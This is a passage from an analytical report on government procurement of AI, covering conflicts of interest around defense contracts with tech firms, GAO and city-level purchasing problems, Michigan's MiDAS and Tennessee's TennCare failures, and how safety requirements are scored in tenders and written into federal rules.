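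Military.com interviewed nearly two dozen officials, analysts and congressional aides for *Tech Executives Commissioned as Senior Army Officers Won't Recuse Themselves* (2025). The interviewees strongly supported bringing technical talent into uniform, but nearly all criticized how the Army had done it, and several feared that later awards to the executives' companies would look like favoritism. An Army spokesperson said that the officers would not make acquisition decisions and that the Army wanted competition.

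The Army gave more detail about its conflict-of-interest rules when it commissioned three more executives in June 2026. According to DefenseScoop's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives into Detachment 201* (2026), members must recuse themselves from anything that affects their financial interests, file confidential disclosures and have a lawyer review each task. The law also bars them from choosing vendors. Alex Miller, the Army's chief technology officer, said Sankar could not work on any AI program as a reservist.

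Both accounts can be true, because an executive can avoid Army decisions about his company while in uniform and still sell to the Army in his day job. Excluding these officers from vendor selection also does less to keep them out of earlier decisions about what the Army needs. The Army says the first group influenced work on munitions supply chains and autonomous systems, but not who advised on what. The public also can't check the disclosures, which are confidential.

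Elon Musk owned xAI while serving as a White House adviser in early 2025. Taylor and Ulmer reported for Reuters that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Musk and xAI staff at the Pentagon on May 21. xAI received its Pentagon agreement in July. Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2025) asked whether officials had discussed the award with Musk while he worked for the government. Her later *Letter to Hegseth re Grok in Classified Systems* cites an NBC News story in which a former defense employee described xAI as a late addition.

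This does not show that Musk influenced the award. xAI was one of a few companies with a leading model, and three competitors got similar agreements. A late addition could mean pressure from above or that someone had noticed a gap in the list. In March 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026) asked the Pentagon for its communications with xAI about a further agreement, on access to classified systems. Communications like these would be the best evidence either way. The Pentagon has kept working with xAI and in August added the company's Grok model to its AI portal (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

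### Palantir's contacts with British ministers

In Britain, the questions concern Peter Mandelson, who held shares in Global Counsel, a consultancy that worked for Palantir. The Week's *Palantir’s growing influence on the British state* reports that, as ambassador in Washington, he helped arrange Prime Minister Keir Starmer's visit to Palantir's showroom on 27 February 2025 and went with him. Starmer met the company's chief executive, Alex Karp. Ten months later, the Ministry of Defence signed its direct award to Palantir. Kemi Badenoch, the Conservative leader, said someone should look closely at the connection because nobody had taken minutes.

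The Cabinet Office told Good Law Project that Starmer's visit was informal and confirmed that Mandelson's embassy had organized it (*Mandelson’s embassy fixed Starmer’s visit to spytech firm*). Ministers told Parliament that Starmer had heard a short presentation, toured the premises and met staff. Parallel Parliament's *Global Counsel* (2026) records a further answer that no Global Counsel staff were present and that the British defence attaché had had no contact with the firm since July 2024.

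The strongest point in the government's favor is that the relationship began before Mandelson became ambassador. Parallel Parliament's *Prime Minister* (2026) carries a minister's answer that the previous, Conservative government made the first direct award in 2022. That doesn't explain why the new contract was so much larger, though, and without minutes nobody outside the room can confirm what the visitors discussed. The ministry's award notice states that officials prepared a conflicts assessment, but doesn't give its findings.

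### The rules and their gaps

US law is strictest about what officials do after they leave government. Below is a summary of GAO's account of the rules for former Pentagon staff.

| Former officials may not | For how long |
|---|---|
| Represent a firm to the government on a contract they worked on personally and substantially | Life |
| Represent a firm on a matter they were responsible for in their last year | 2 years |
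| Represent a firm to their old agency, if they were senior | 1 year |
| Take pay from a contractor after playing certain roles in its contracts above $10 million | 1 year |
| Lobby on defense matters, if they were generals, admirals or civilian equivalents | 1 or 2 years, by rank |

The bans on representation still allow a former official to help a company with the contract he used to administer, provided he doesn't contact the agency or share nonpublic information. The ban on pay has an exception for divisions of the company that make different products. Enforcement is hard to judge. The Pentagon's inspector general told GAO that it doesn't track violations, and ten contractors that supplied staff data reported 816 former officials, while government records showed 1,149.

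Officials must also step aside from decisions about a company while they negotiate a job with it, as Open Casebook's *Revolving Doors* explains. In 2017 a Pentagon product manager sought work at Amazon while helping to plan JEDI, a cloud contract that Amazon hoped to win. The inspector general found that he had broken the rules by hiding the talks and making false statements about them. The Justice Department declined to prosecute.

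The law is weaker on officials who come from industry. They normally have to avoid matters involving a former employer for only a year, unless they still have a financial interest in it. Presidents have added ethics pledges for their appointees, but a successor can cancel them, as happened to President Biden's pledge in January 2025. In April 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026) asked Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg to extend his recusal to his whole time in office and to cut all ties, including his family's, with Cerberus, the investment firm he co-founded.

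Musk was a special government employee, a category for temporary staff who may serve up to 130 days in a year. The main criminal law on conflicts of interest bars them from working on matters that affect their own finances, but other restrictions are looser for them, and many file confidential financial disclosures.

Separate rules on organizational conflicts of interest apply to companies. A contractor generally can't write a specification and then bid on the work, evaluate its own products, or compete with inside information from another contract. Agencies can exclude the firm or require it to wall off the staff involved. But these rules concern work a company does under contract, so they may not cover a company whose executive advises the Army in uniform.

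### One government as customer, regulator and promoter

Conflicts can also arise when no official has a private interest. The US government buys from AI companies, regulates them and promotes them abroad, and some officials are involved in more than one of these activities. Emil Michael, who helps decide what the Pentagon buys, also sits on President Trump's "super intelligence" task force. The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate* reports that he promised to use export controls and other executive powers against uncooperative companies.

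A government that can block a supplier's exports may get terms that competition would not have produced, whereas an ordinary customer can only take its business elsewhere. Such pressure may serve the public interest, for instance if it secures government testing of a dangerous model. But it is favoritism if companies that give way on regulation can expect contracts and companies that resist can expect to lose them, even if no official gains from it.

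An agency that relies on one company's model also has a reason to regulate that company leniently. Firms value people who understand regulators, and Emery and Faccio found that firms hired 10 to 29 percent more former officials after the rules governing those firms were markedly tightened. A former official from an agency that both buys and regulates could help a firm with procurement and regulation.

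Dividing the roles among departments offers some protection but produces mixed messages. FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick indicated that Anthropic and Trump were "in tune", while Michael said the company was still a supply chain risk. Anthropic could lose the Pentagon as a customer and still win back civilian agencies. If one official had controlled all these decisions, it would have had no one else in government to approach.

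Promotion creates a subtler problem, because ministers who announce a company's investment don't want to see it fail. British ministers are in that position with Palantir's promised investment. The Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital can take shares in companies, and awarding a contract to one of them would raise the value of the government's shares.

*Letter to DoD IG re Corruption in Pentagon Awards Process* (2026), from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, describes proposals for the fiscal 2027 defense bill, including a code of conduct for staff of a Pentagon office that invests in companies. A Senate committee also considered barring that office from investing in companies in which the president, cabinet members or their families hold a stake. The ban would address private holdings, but the Pentagon would still choose between companies it partly owns and companies it doesn't.

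## Public benefit systems and buyers who depend on the seller's expertise

A supplier can shape what an agency buys without hiring its officials or making donations. Officials who can't describe exactly what they need or check what they have received have to take the supplier's word on both. The agency's decisions can then come to serve the supplier year after year, which is capture, even if everyone involved is honest.

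Officials who don't know what AI can do often learn it from sales demonstrations, so the requirements they write start to resemble the product. Once the system is running, they may judge it by figures that are easy to produce, such as claims processed or money recovered, which don't measure how many decisions were wrong. When something breaks, only the supplier's engineers can find the cause, so the agency has little basis for disputing the diagnosis, the schedule or the bill.

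An agency that depends on a seller's expertise can get a second opinion by hiring its own specialists or an independent firm. It then needs someone who understands that opinion and has the authority to act on it. Some of the agencies described below lacked either the understanding or the authority.

### What GAO found in 13 federal purchases

For its April 2026 review, GAO studied 13 AI acquisitions at the Pentagon, GSA and the departments of Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs. Its auditors read 44 contracts and agreements that these agencies signed between September 2018 and February 2025. They chose the 13 acquisitions for variety, so they show what can go wrong but not how often.

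Some of the purchases began with a need the agency had identified. In others, a vendor introduced AI that the agency had not required, as with the chatbot that came with GSA's maintenance software. Veterans Affairs likewise obtained AI inside a medical software package it ordered from GSA's catalog. GAO notes that agencies get new capabilities faster this way than through ordinary planning. But if the contract has no terms on AI, the agency is more exposed to unexpected costs and to "model drift", a decline in reliability over time. An agency that never specified a chatbot's purpose also has no standard for testing it.

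GAO also interviewed Commerce Department officials. It grouped the problems officials described into six areas and confirmed that all five agencies had faced problems in all six.

| Area of difficulty | Example |
|---|---|
| Access to technical experts | Officials buying software to help assess veterans' benefit claims struggled to write criteria for choosing the supplier |
| Rights over data and intellectual property | Staff on the Maven imagery program held a two-day meeting on data rights and still wanted more training |
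| Slow procedures | Leaders at Veterans Affairs said a contract could take two years to award |
| Requirements and contract terms | The same department's standard security clauses did not protect veterans' information well enough |
| Testing before and after the award | GSA repeatedly tests leading models to see whether new versions justify prices that are often much higher |
| Pricing and total cost | One proposal for targeting software on an Army combat vehicle came to about $300,000 per vehicle per year |

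The shortage of experts probably makes most of the other problems worse. If the selection criteria for benefits software don't separate good systems from bad ones, the contract may go to whoever writes the best proposal. Price is the easiest thing for a non-expert to check. The Army calculated that the targeting software would cost more than $500 million a year in license fees alone, and rejected the proposal. Veterans Affairs could not have used such a simple calculation to find out which supplier's software read claims most accurately.

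Officials at the four agencies whose AI purchases GAO examined said they did not systematically record lessons from them, because their departments' policies did not require it. When Veterans Affairs dropped its software for detecting suicidal thinking, it documented no lessons, although it had several other AI purchases for suicide prevention. FEMA found that its damage-assessment model had trouble telling types of dwellings apart, and staff expected more errors in regions unlike those in its training images. They told the vendor but kept no record of the problems. FEMA then kept the vendor for another 12 months, before Homeland Security reported in February 2026 that it had retired the system.

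An agency that doesn't record what it learns loses that knowledge when staff leave, while the supplier may still have it. All four agencies accepted GAO's recommendation to collect lessons, and Homeland Security planned to change its guidance by July 2026. GAO checked the policies in force in September 2025, three months before a White House deadline for updating them, so some may have improved since.

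The Maven program shows that agencies can learn from experience. After its early contracts proved too vague, it gave several vendors relatively small contracts to test their products before making larger commitments, and brought computer scientists and testers into its decisions. But officials at all the agencies told GAO that they had been left to work out on their own how to buy AI.

### How AI reaches city governments

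City governments usually have fewer specialists than federal departments. For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities between December 2023 and June 2024. Five of the cities could not develop AI themselves, so they relied entirely on outside suppliers.

Cities decide how closely to review a purchase mainly based on its price. Below a certain amount, which varies by city, an employee can often pay with a city card without involving the procurement office. This works for office supplies, but an AI tool can be free and still handle sensitive information. One employee used a free transcription tool that could have passed residents' details to the vendor, which might have used them to improve its models. Gifts can escape review for the same reason. Palantir gave New Orleans its predictive policing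 technology as a "philanthropic gift".

A city can also "piggyback" on a contract that another government negotiated, often without adding its own terms. Or it may get AI through an update to software it already uses. Several employees struggled to turn off new AI features in office software they couldn't do without. One city stopped paying for Zoom because it was uncomfortable with the AI notetaker.

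Based on interviews rather than a count of purchases, Johnson and colleagues conclude that cities acquire most AI outside formal tenders. They found their interviewees through personal contacts, which skewed the sample toward large cities. Smaller cities may well be worse off, since their employees were more likely to feel unprepared and less likely to know where to get help.

A formal tender doesn't guarantee that anyone asks the right questions. During one chatbot purchase, the city and the vendor never discussed the risk of wrong answers. Another city, struggling to reach its vendor, discovered that its contract allowed only five support calls. A privacy manager said her department asked vendors for performance figures but didn't know which were good enough. When a vendor of gunshot detection software supplied no evaluations, city staff had to develop their own measures.

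Some vendors answered questions openly, and one maker of autonomous drones disclosed weaknesses, which helped the city decide where not to fly them. Many others refused, often citing intellectual property. The outcome then depended on who could reject the purchase. One IT director turned down a product because the vendor called basic performance information proprietary, which was not an acceptable answer under city policy. In other cities, reviewers could only advise, and many purchases went ahead even though the vendor had failed to meet the city's standards.

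Three of the seven cities had set up a separate AI review that could cover free tools as well as expensive ones. The review worked best in a city where every purchase already went through one online system. Elsewhere, an employee could start using a tool without telling the reviewers.

### Why benefits are a hard case

An office worker who gets bad answers from a chatbot can complain or stop using it, but someone claiming unemployment pay or public health insurance can't take the claim to another agency and has no say in whose software processes it. The supplier's customer is the agency, which may not notice the errors because its officials see totals rather than the letters sent to people the system has wrongly refused.

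Auditors look for losses from payments to people who don't qualify, but a wrongful refusal saves the agency money at first, and the agency may hear of it only if the person understands the refusal letter and appeals in time. An agency can therefore stay satisfied for years with a supplier whose product refuses too many people.

### Michigan's unemployment fraud system

Michigan bought its system when it badly needed money. By 2010, after the recession, its Unemployment Insurance Agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion, and state auditors had found that it had not collected fraud penalties for more than three years (Carr 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*). The agency wanted software that would find fraud and recover the money.

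Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency first hired CSG Government Solutions, a Chicago consulting company, to help write the request for proposals. CSG then ran the office that oversaw the project. In August 2011 the agency signed a contract with FAST Enterprises, a software company, to adapt one of FAST's existing products. The resulting system, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), started handling benefits in October 2013. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* puts the system's cost at $47 million.

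In *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC* (December 2020), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described how MiDAS worked. When an employer's records and a claimant's statements didn't match, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire. It found fraud by default if the claimant didn't answer within 10 days online or 14 days on paper. Some multiple-choice answers also produced a fraud finding, even if the claimant wrote that the mistake was unintentional. Claimants then had 30 days to appeal. After that, MiDAS demanded repayment and a penalty, took tax refunds, and started the process by which the agency garnished wages.

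MiDAS used fixed rules and was, in the court's words, "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". Officials could have read those rules before switching it on. A model that learns patterns from data would be harder to inspect, so an agency that accepted rules like these would need more help evaluating modern AI.

An agency witness testified that the agency alone controlled MiDAS's rules, and FAST turned them into code. CSG advised the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud, and to remove some of the answers that cleared a claimant. It also advised that the form state the accusation clearly and that an examiner review each decision MiDAS proposed, but the agency adopted neither safeguard. CSG's chief executive said CSG had no power to set policy or choose the rules.

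CSG was responsible for keeping the project on schedule and on budget and making sure MiDAS did what the agency had asked for. A system could meet all three goals and still accuse the wrong people. In a second opinion in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, the court quotes the agency's director, Sharon Moffet-Massey, as saying that despite an occasional hiccup "it did what we thought it was to do."

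Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who had previously led the agency, testified that he recommended against the fraud rules and that nobody acted on his advice. It is unclear from the record which director he told. He himself later drafted the agency's letter to the US Labor Department defending automatic decisions. Still, if his account is right, the agency had in-house expertise but no procedure requiring anyone to answer him.

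The agency switched off automatic fraud decisions in August 2015, after staff warned that MiDAS was finding fraud too often. In November the Labor Department formally found that the practice had broken federal rules. MiDAS had flagged 53,633 cases, and a state review of some of them found that 93 percent of those reviewed were wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). Carr puts the number of people wrongly accused at about 40,000.

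The errors first cost claimants money. The agency demanded $7,095 from Patti Jo Cahoo, the lead plaintiff in the federal case, plus a penalty of four times that amount, $28,380. It had sent her questionnaire to an online account after she stopped claiming benefits. She said she never saw it, though she admitted deleting some of the agency's emails. Other claimants lost homes or went bankrupt. The state later returned money it had taken, and in January 2024 a Michigan court approved a $20 million settlement, paid by the state, for about 3,000 people.

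The district court found enough evidence to let the claims against FAST and CSG continue, although both companies argued that they had not caused the plaintiffs' injuries. The agency's leaders avoided a trial. According to Justia's summary of *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), an appeals court ruled that the plaintiffs had not shown a violation of clearly established law.

Michigan extended the contract of its supplier, FAST, annually for years, including a $4.28 million extension in the fall of 2020, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan changed unemployment rules. Now 648,000 may have to repay benefits* (2021). During the pandemic, the state asked FAST for more than 150 changes to the program. The extensions don't prove favoritism, because the agency had to keep paying benefits and had no other system to do it with.

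In its reply to state auditors, *Performance Audit Fraud and Investigation Activities* (2023), the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency wrote that an aging system and "vendor dependence" had hampered its ability to make changes. The agency's MiDAS software, which had once imposed fraud penalties too freely, could not impose them on claims under the special pandemic programs, and it still had not been reprogrammed to do so. The software had also run its checks in the wrong order, so some claims in spring 2020 reached a first payment before the fraud check.

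In November 2022, Michigan chose the consulting firm Deloitte to replace MiDAS. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Audit of unemployment claims processing ignores context* (2023) describes a $78 million "open system" that would give the agency easier access to its own data. Deloitte's staff had been helping the agency's fraud investigators since July 2020, so the firm presumably knew the agency's problems better than an outside bidder would have, though this doesn't show that it won unfairly.

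In early 2023 the agency's director told Bridge Michigan that installing the system would take two years once the contract was final. The two sides signed in April 2023, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *New, modern computer system coming to UIA with Deloitte contract signing* (2023). The new system, MiUI, started on November 9, 2026, according to Briscoe's *Michigan rolls out new unemployment system* (2026). Michigan therefore stopped using MiDAS three and a half years after the signing and more than eleven years after it turned off the automatic fraud decisions. It is too early to tell whether the open design will make Deloitte easier to replace than FAST was.

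### Tennessee's Medicaid system

Tennessee's Medicaid program, TennCare, insures about 1.7 million people, including low-income children, pregnant women and people with disabilities. In March 2019 it introduced a computer system, TEDS, to decide who qualifies. The National Health Law Program, one of the groups that sued the state, describes Deloitte as the system's operator in its *Case Explainer*.

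Thirty-five children and adults who had lost coverage sued in 2020. They alleged that about 250,000 children had lost their insurance because of paperwork problems, according to the National Center for Law and Economic Justice's *Federal court*. The state contested the claims.

In August 2024, after a five-day trial in *A.M.C. v. Smith*, a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee ruled largely for the plaintiffs. He found that "programming errors and design defects" had kept TennCare from consistently considering every category of eligibility. The system failed to use information that TennCare already held. It also missed some categories for people with disabilities, which violated the Americans with Disabilities Act.

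Medicaid has dozens of categories, and the difficult ones depend on a person's history. One covers people who used to receive both Social Security and a federal payment for poor people who are elderly or disabled. If they lost that payment but would still qualify for it without later cost-of-living increases in their Social Security, they can keep Medicaid. To find them, a system has to look up past benefits and redo the calculation without the increases. About 80 percent of TennCare's members qualify under simpler income rules for children, pregnant women and parents. If a state tested the system on a random sample of files, the system could therefore score well even if it failed many of the disabled people whose eligibility is hardest to establish.

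TennCare's letters made the errors harder to find. In them, the program claimed to have considered all the rules and facts, which the judge found misleading, and cited a 95-page set of regulations as the legal basis. It also refused hearings to people when it decided that their appeals raised no valid factual dispute.

The plaintiffs sued TennCare's director, not the state's contractor, Deloitte. They did not ask for damages, so a victory would not make the state or Deloitte compensate people for the time they went uninsured, although those people might claim past benefits through a separate state procedure. The judge also rejected some of the plaintiffs' claims and praised the diligence of many TennCare employees.

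### Failures any supplier would have repeated

A better procurement process would not have prevented all of this harm. One test is whether a different supplier, given the same instructions, would have produced the same result.

| Failure | Would another supplier have repeated it? |
|---|---|
| Michigan treated an unanswered questionnaire as fraud | Yes, because the agency wrote the rule |
| Michigan let software decide fraud cases without an examiner | Yes, unless the supplier refused the work |
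| A fault in importing data left MiDAS without information it needed | Not necessarily, and good testing might have caught it |
| Tennessee's system skipped some eligibility categories | Not necessarily, since the law required it to check them |
| Tennessee refused hearings to people whose appeals it considered groundless | Yes, because this was the state's policy |

The evidence for blaming policy is strongest in Michigan. Agency staff who decided cases by hand had to follow the same rules as MiDAS, so they too would have found fraud when someone didn't reply. Replacing FAST in 2014 would have changed little. The import fault, however, which Government Technology reports from records the Detroit Free Press obtained, was a failure of building and testing, and it meant that MiDAS often accused people without all the relevant information.

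The two kinds of failure can also make each other worse. The agency set the policy, but a consultant hired for its expertise had encouraged the agency to find fraud more readily. MiDAS then applied the policy to tens of thousands of people, at night and within seconds, which examiners could not have done. A tender that required the supplier to test MiDAS on old cases, and examiners to check the results, would probably have exposed both the bad rule and the missing data.

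### The Medicaid deadline of January 2027

States now have to make large changes to their Medicaid systems by January 2027. From then, federal law requires most states to make many adults on Medicaid show that they work, study or volunteer for 80 hours a month. Some people are exempt, such as those with serious medical conditions.

The deadline gives existing contractors a strong position, even if a state is unhappy with their work. Michigan's experience suggests that a state could not have replaced its whole system between the law's passage in 2025 and the deadline. The firm that runs the current system already knows the code and the data, so a state may have little choice but to pay it for the changes. A rival could still build a separate tool for reporting hours, but the tool would have to exchange data with the main system.

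Some people will lose coverage because they don't meet the new requirement, which is a result of the policy that no supplier can prevent. Others will lose it because the system doesn't recognize that they are exempt or already working, even though the state may hold the records that prove it. This would be similar to the failure in Tennessee. States could look for it before January by testing the changes on the files of people they know to be exempt, with extra cases from the rarest categories.

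## How safety requirements are scored and written into contracts

A safety requirement is a condition in a tender or contract on testing, reliability, security, human oversight or permitted use. Testing a system like MiDAS on old cases before switching it on costs money, so a supplier that includes it in its bid looks more expensive than one that doesn't. The requirement's effect on safety depends on how much weight it carries when officials pick the winner, and on whether anyone can later check that the supplier complied.

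### Why price competition works against safety

Suppose two suppliers offer an agency software to screen benefit claims. The careful supplier would spend $10 million, including the cost of thorough testing, on a system worth $16 million to the public. The careless one would spend $8 million on a system worth $9 million. Each supplier knows which kind it is, but the agency can't tell them apart. If the agency picks the lowest bid, the careless supplier wins by bidding just under $10 million, and the public pays almost $1 million more than the system is worth.

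The agency would do better to offer $10 million to one of the two suppliers at random. Either would accept, and the public would gain $2.5 million on average. Capping the price at $8 million would gain only $1 million, because the careful supplier would drop out. Alejandro Manelli and Daniel Vincent worked out the general case in *Optimal Procurement Mechanisms* (1995). When better quality costs more to supply and its value to the buyer rises faster than its cost, an auction can be a poor way to buy, and the buyer may do best by making take-it-or-leave-it offers to suppliers in turn.

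This is a reasonable argument for buying without competition, but it assumes that the official has no favorite among the suppliers. The agency would also still get the careless supplier half the time. A reliable test would let it choose the careful one every time and gain $6 million, so in this example the test would be worth buying for anything less than $3.5 million.

Testing at delivery is not enough, because a supplier keeps making choices after the award. *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) studies incomplete contracts, which can't spell out everything the buyer cares about, using private prisons as its main example. A prison company can save money on guards in ways that lead to more violence, and it cuts too far because it keeps the savings while prisoners bear much of the harm. An AI supplier on a flat fee could similarly save money by sending more questions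 to a smaller, cheaper model or by testing each update less.

Hart, Shleifer and Vishny found that the case for government doing the work itself is strongest when cost cutting badly harms quality, innovation matters little and procurement is corrupt. Innovation matters a great deal in AI, so their theory does not support agencies building their own models. It better supports having government staff do the testing and make the final decision on a claim.

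Private buyers, who spend their own money, often avoid auctions for work that is hard to specify. *Auctions versus Negotiations in Procurement* (Bajari, McMillan and Tadelis, 2009) examined private building contracts in Northern California from 1995 to 2000. Owners negotiated almost half of them, and did so more often when the project was complex or few bidders were available. One reason is that a contractor who spots a flaw in the plans during an auction may keep quiet and charge for the correction later. An agency buying AI faces much the same problem, but its officials can also use a negotiation to help a friend.

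### A worked example

A scoring rule is meant to reward quality while preserving competition. In *Design Competition through Multidimensional Auctions* (1993), Yeon-Koo Che modeled suppliers who bid on both price and quality. Che found that a buyer should publish a rule that rewards quality somewhat less than the buyer values it, because this pushes the most efficient firms to bid more aggressively. A modest weight on safety therefore does not prove carelessness or favoritism. But Che assumed that the buyer could hold the winner to the quality it offered. That assumption may not hold when evaluators score a written safety plan, because the plan is only a promise.

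In a hypothetical tender, Bid A costs $10 million and has a safety score of 60 out of 100, while Bid B costs $12 million and scores 90. Each bid's price score is 100 times the lowest price divided by its own price, so A gets 100 and B gets 83.3. With weights of 70 percent on price and 30 percent on safety, A's total is 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 60 = 88, and B's is 0.7 × 83.3 + 0.3 × 90 = 85.3.

| Weight on safety | Bid A | Bid B | Winner |
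|---|---|---|---|
| 30 percent | 88 | 85.3 | A |
| 40 percent | 84 | 86 | B |
| 40 percent, with 10 extra safety points for A | 88 | 86 | A |

The winner changes when the weight reaches about 36 percent. An official who expects bids like these can pick the winner by setting the weight at 30 or 40 percent, either of which would look reasonable in a tender document.

The weight given to safety also determines how much more the agency will pay for it. At 30 percent, B could charge up to about $11.5 million and still beat A, so the agency is in effect willing to pay an extra $1.5 million for 30 more safety points. At 40 percent, it would pay an extra $2.5 million. Officials rarely seem to state this tradeoff in dollars, though doing so would help them check whether it is the one they intended.

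A friendly evaluator can have the same effect after the bids arrive. At a 40 percent safety weight, A needs just over five extra safety points to win, and ten give it a comfortable margin. Honest evaluators could easily differ by that much on the same safety plan. Raising the weight doesn't solve this, because each extra point then counts for more. *Competitive Procurement with Corruption* (Burguet and Che, 2004) studies bribed evaluators and concludes that a buyer who faces them should put less weight on quality. An agency that distrusts its evaluators therefore has a reason to give safety less weight, unless it can measure safety without relying on their judgment.

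The price formula also lets a losing bid change which of the other bids wins. With a 35 percent weight on safety, A beats B by 86 to 85.7. Suppose a third bid, C, costs $9 million and has a safety score of 20. C finishes last with 72, but its low price reduces the price points of A and B, and B now beats A by 80.3 to 79.5. A firm that wanted B to win could submit C with no hope of getting the contract. Agencies can prevent this by comparing each price with a fixed amount that they publish in advance.

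### Scores, pass marks and tests

A pass mark is harder to get around. If the agency rejects any bid with a safety score below 75, A is disqualified, and even ten extra points from a friendly evaluator would raise its score only to 70. But that leaves B as the only bidder. If A could compete and safety had a 40 percent weight, B could charge at most $12.5 million and still win. Without A, only the agency's budget and its willingness to rerun the tender limit B's price.

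| Method | How an official could tilt it | Effect on the number of bidders |
|---|---|---|
| Scored safety | Add a few points, or choose a weight that suits a favorite | Small, since a low price can make up for a weak score |
| Pass mark | Set the mark, or the proof it requires, just above a rival's level | Can be large, and may leave a single bid |
| Independent test | Choose tasks that one product does well, or leak the questions | Small if the agency pays, larger if each bidder must |

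US federal evaluators often assign ratings such as "good" or "outstanding" instead of points, and explain why a better proposal is worth a higher price. This does little to prevent favoritism, because an official can raise a "good" to an "outstanding" as easily as a 60 to a 70. Under another method, called "lowest price technically acceptable", an agency sets pass marks and takes the cheapest bid that meets them, so a supplier gets no reward for being safer than the minimum. In a 2016 law, Congress told the Pentagon to avoid this method where practicable when buying information technology and cybersecurity services.

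An independent test is the hardest of the three to manipulate, provided that officials set the tasks and the pass mark before they see any bids. The lack of a universal AI test, which NIST officials described to GAO, is a limited obstacle because an agency needs to test a system only for its own use, not for safety in general. A benefits agency, for example, can measure how often the system wrongly refuses people on a few thousand old claims whose correct answers it already has. Preparing those files takes skilled staff, and agencies are short of them.

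### When a safety requirement helps one supplier

Safety is a convenient reason for officials who want to steer a contract, because few people will argue against it in public. The Czech university that specified how fast a printer must produce its first page had to invent a need, but an official buying AI could cite safety to require a security certificate that only one company holds, or three years of use in a similar agency. Officials may impose either condition in good faith. A useful check is whether the tender describes the result the agency needs or only one way of proving it. EU procurement law gives more weight to the result, since buyers who ask for a particular standard or certificate must generally accept an equivalent.

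Compliance costs can shut firms out even when nobody intends it. If meeting a safety requirement costs $500,000 whatever the size of the contract, it adds 1 percent to the cost of a $50 million contract and 50 percent to a $1 million one. Trade groups made this argument in August 2026 about the AI clause that GSA was drafting. ACT's *Public Comments of the Association for Competitive Technology* (2026) presents small technology firms' side, and PSC (2026), a contractors' association, urged GSA to reduce burdens and phase in the requirements. Lobbyists oppose most regulation on these grounds, so their comments don't prove the point. But the arithmetic is sound, and large suppliers with compliance departments can meet rules that would drive a ten-person company out of the market.

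### The White House memo on unbiased AI

In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that follow two "unbiased AI principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued purchasing guidance for the order that December, in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to revise their procurement policies, according to Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*. The guidance lapses in December 2027 unless OMB extends it. OMB left national security systems to other policies, so the guidance may not apply to much of the defense work that makes up most federal AI contracts.

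Under the memo, suppliers must give agencies enough documentation to judge a model's risks, including "model, system, and/or data cards", which are short reports on how a company trained a model, what it tested and which risks it found. Suppliers must also give users a way to report outputs that break the principles. The Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts* describes the core of the policy as telling vendors to measure and disclose political bias in their own models.

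The weakness is that suppliers score the safety of their own systems. In the worked example, with safety weighted at 40 percent, A would win by 96 to 86 if its supplier reported a safety score of 90 instead of 60. Merve Hickok's *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (2026) centers its criticism on this problem. OMB set no minimum level of detail for the cards, so two suppliers can send cards that an agency cannot compare. User complaints may go only to the supplier, which has an interest in playing them down.

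Self-evaluation has some merit because the company knows its model best and risks heavy penalties if it knowingly lies to the government to get paid. The penalties discourage outright lies but do little to stop a company from picking tests on which its model looks good. OMB's general AI purchasing memo of April 2025 still calls for independent evaluation, so the rules as a whole are stronger than the December memo alone. But an agency in a hurry may accept a system card without seeking further evaluation.

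Hickok also doubts that language models can judge factual accuracy at all. Agencies can test accuracy without settling that question, by comparing a model's answers with known facts. Neutrality is much harder to test. A coalition that includes Hickok's organization, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, told OMB that xAI's Grok violates the president's order. It cited Grok's replies about a "white genocide" in South Africa and replies casting doubt on the Holocaust death toll. xAI had blamed the South Africa replies on an unauthorized change to Grok's instructions. The government has kept expanding its use of Grok. Agencies don't publish test results for the versions they use, so outsiders can't tell whether officials investigated and rejected the complaint or never investigated it.

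The memo also asks agencies to change existing contracts only "to the extent practicable". When Hickok was writing in March 2026, this exempted nearly every leading model, since GSA already had agreements with their makers. The exemption matters less now, because GSA could add terms when it renewed its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic last autumn.

### GSA's AI clause

GSA has written a standard contract clause that gives agencies enforceable rights against suppliers. GSA published a draft on March 6, 2026, and soon extended the comment period to April 3, as GovWin's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) reported. It proposed a revised version in June, took comments until August 3 and issued a final text at the end of September. The clause became mandatory for new contracts on October 19 as a "class deviation", a change to GSA's own purchasing rules that takes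 effect before formal rulemaking. The formal rulemaking, with another round of comments, is still to come.

| | March draft | June proposal | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | All AI systems | Language models, unless incidental or built into common products | Language models that are a material feature and handle government data |
| Foreign AI | Banned | Maximum use of US-controlled models; no control by adversary governments | Foreign-control limits stay, with exceptions for fully open models |
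| Neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to follow the unbiased AI principles | No intentional partisan slant, including through training data or prompts | "Reasonable efforts" toward accuracy and objectivity |
| Suspension | Until the supplier fixes the problem | Until the supplier fixes the problem | At any time |
| Supplier's liability for removal costs | Reasonable costs, no cap | Capped, with the percentage left blank | Capped at 25 percent of the affected order |

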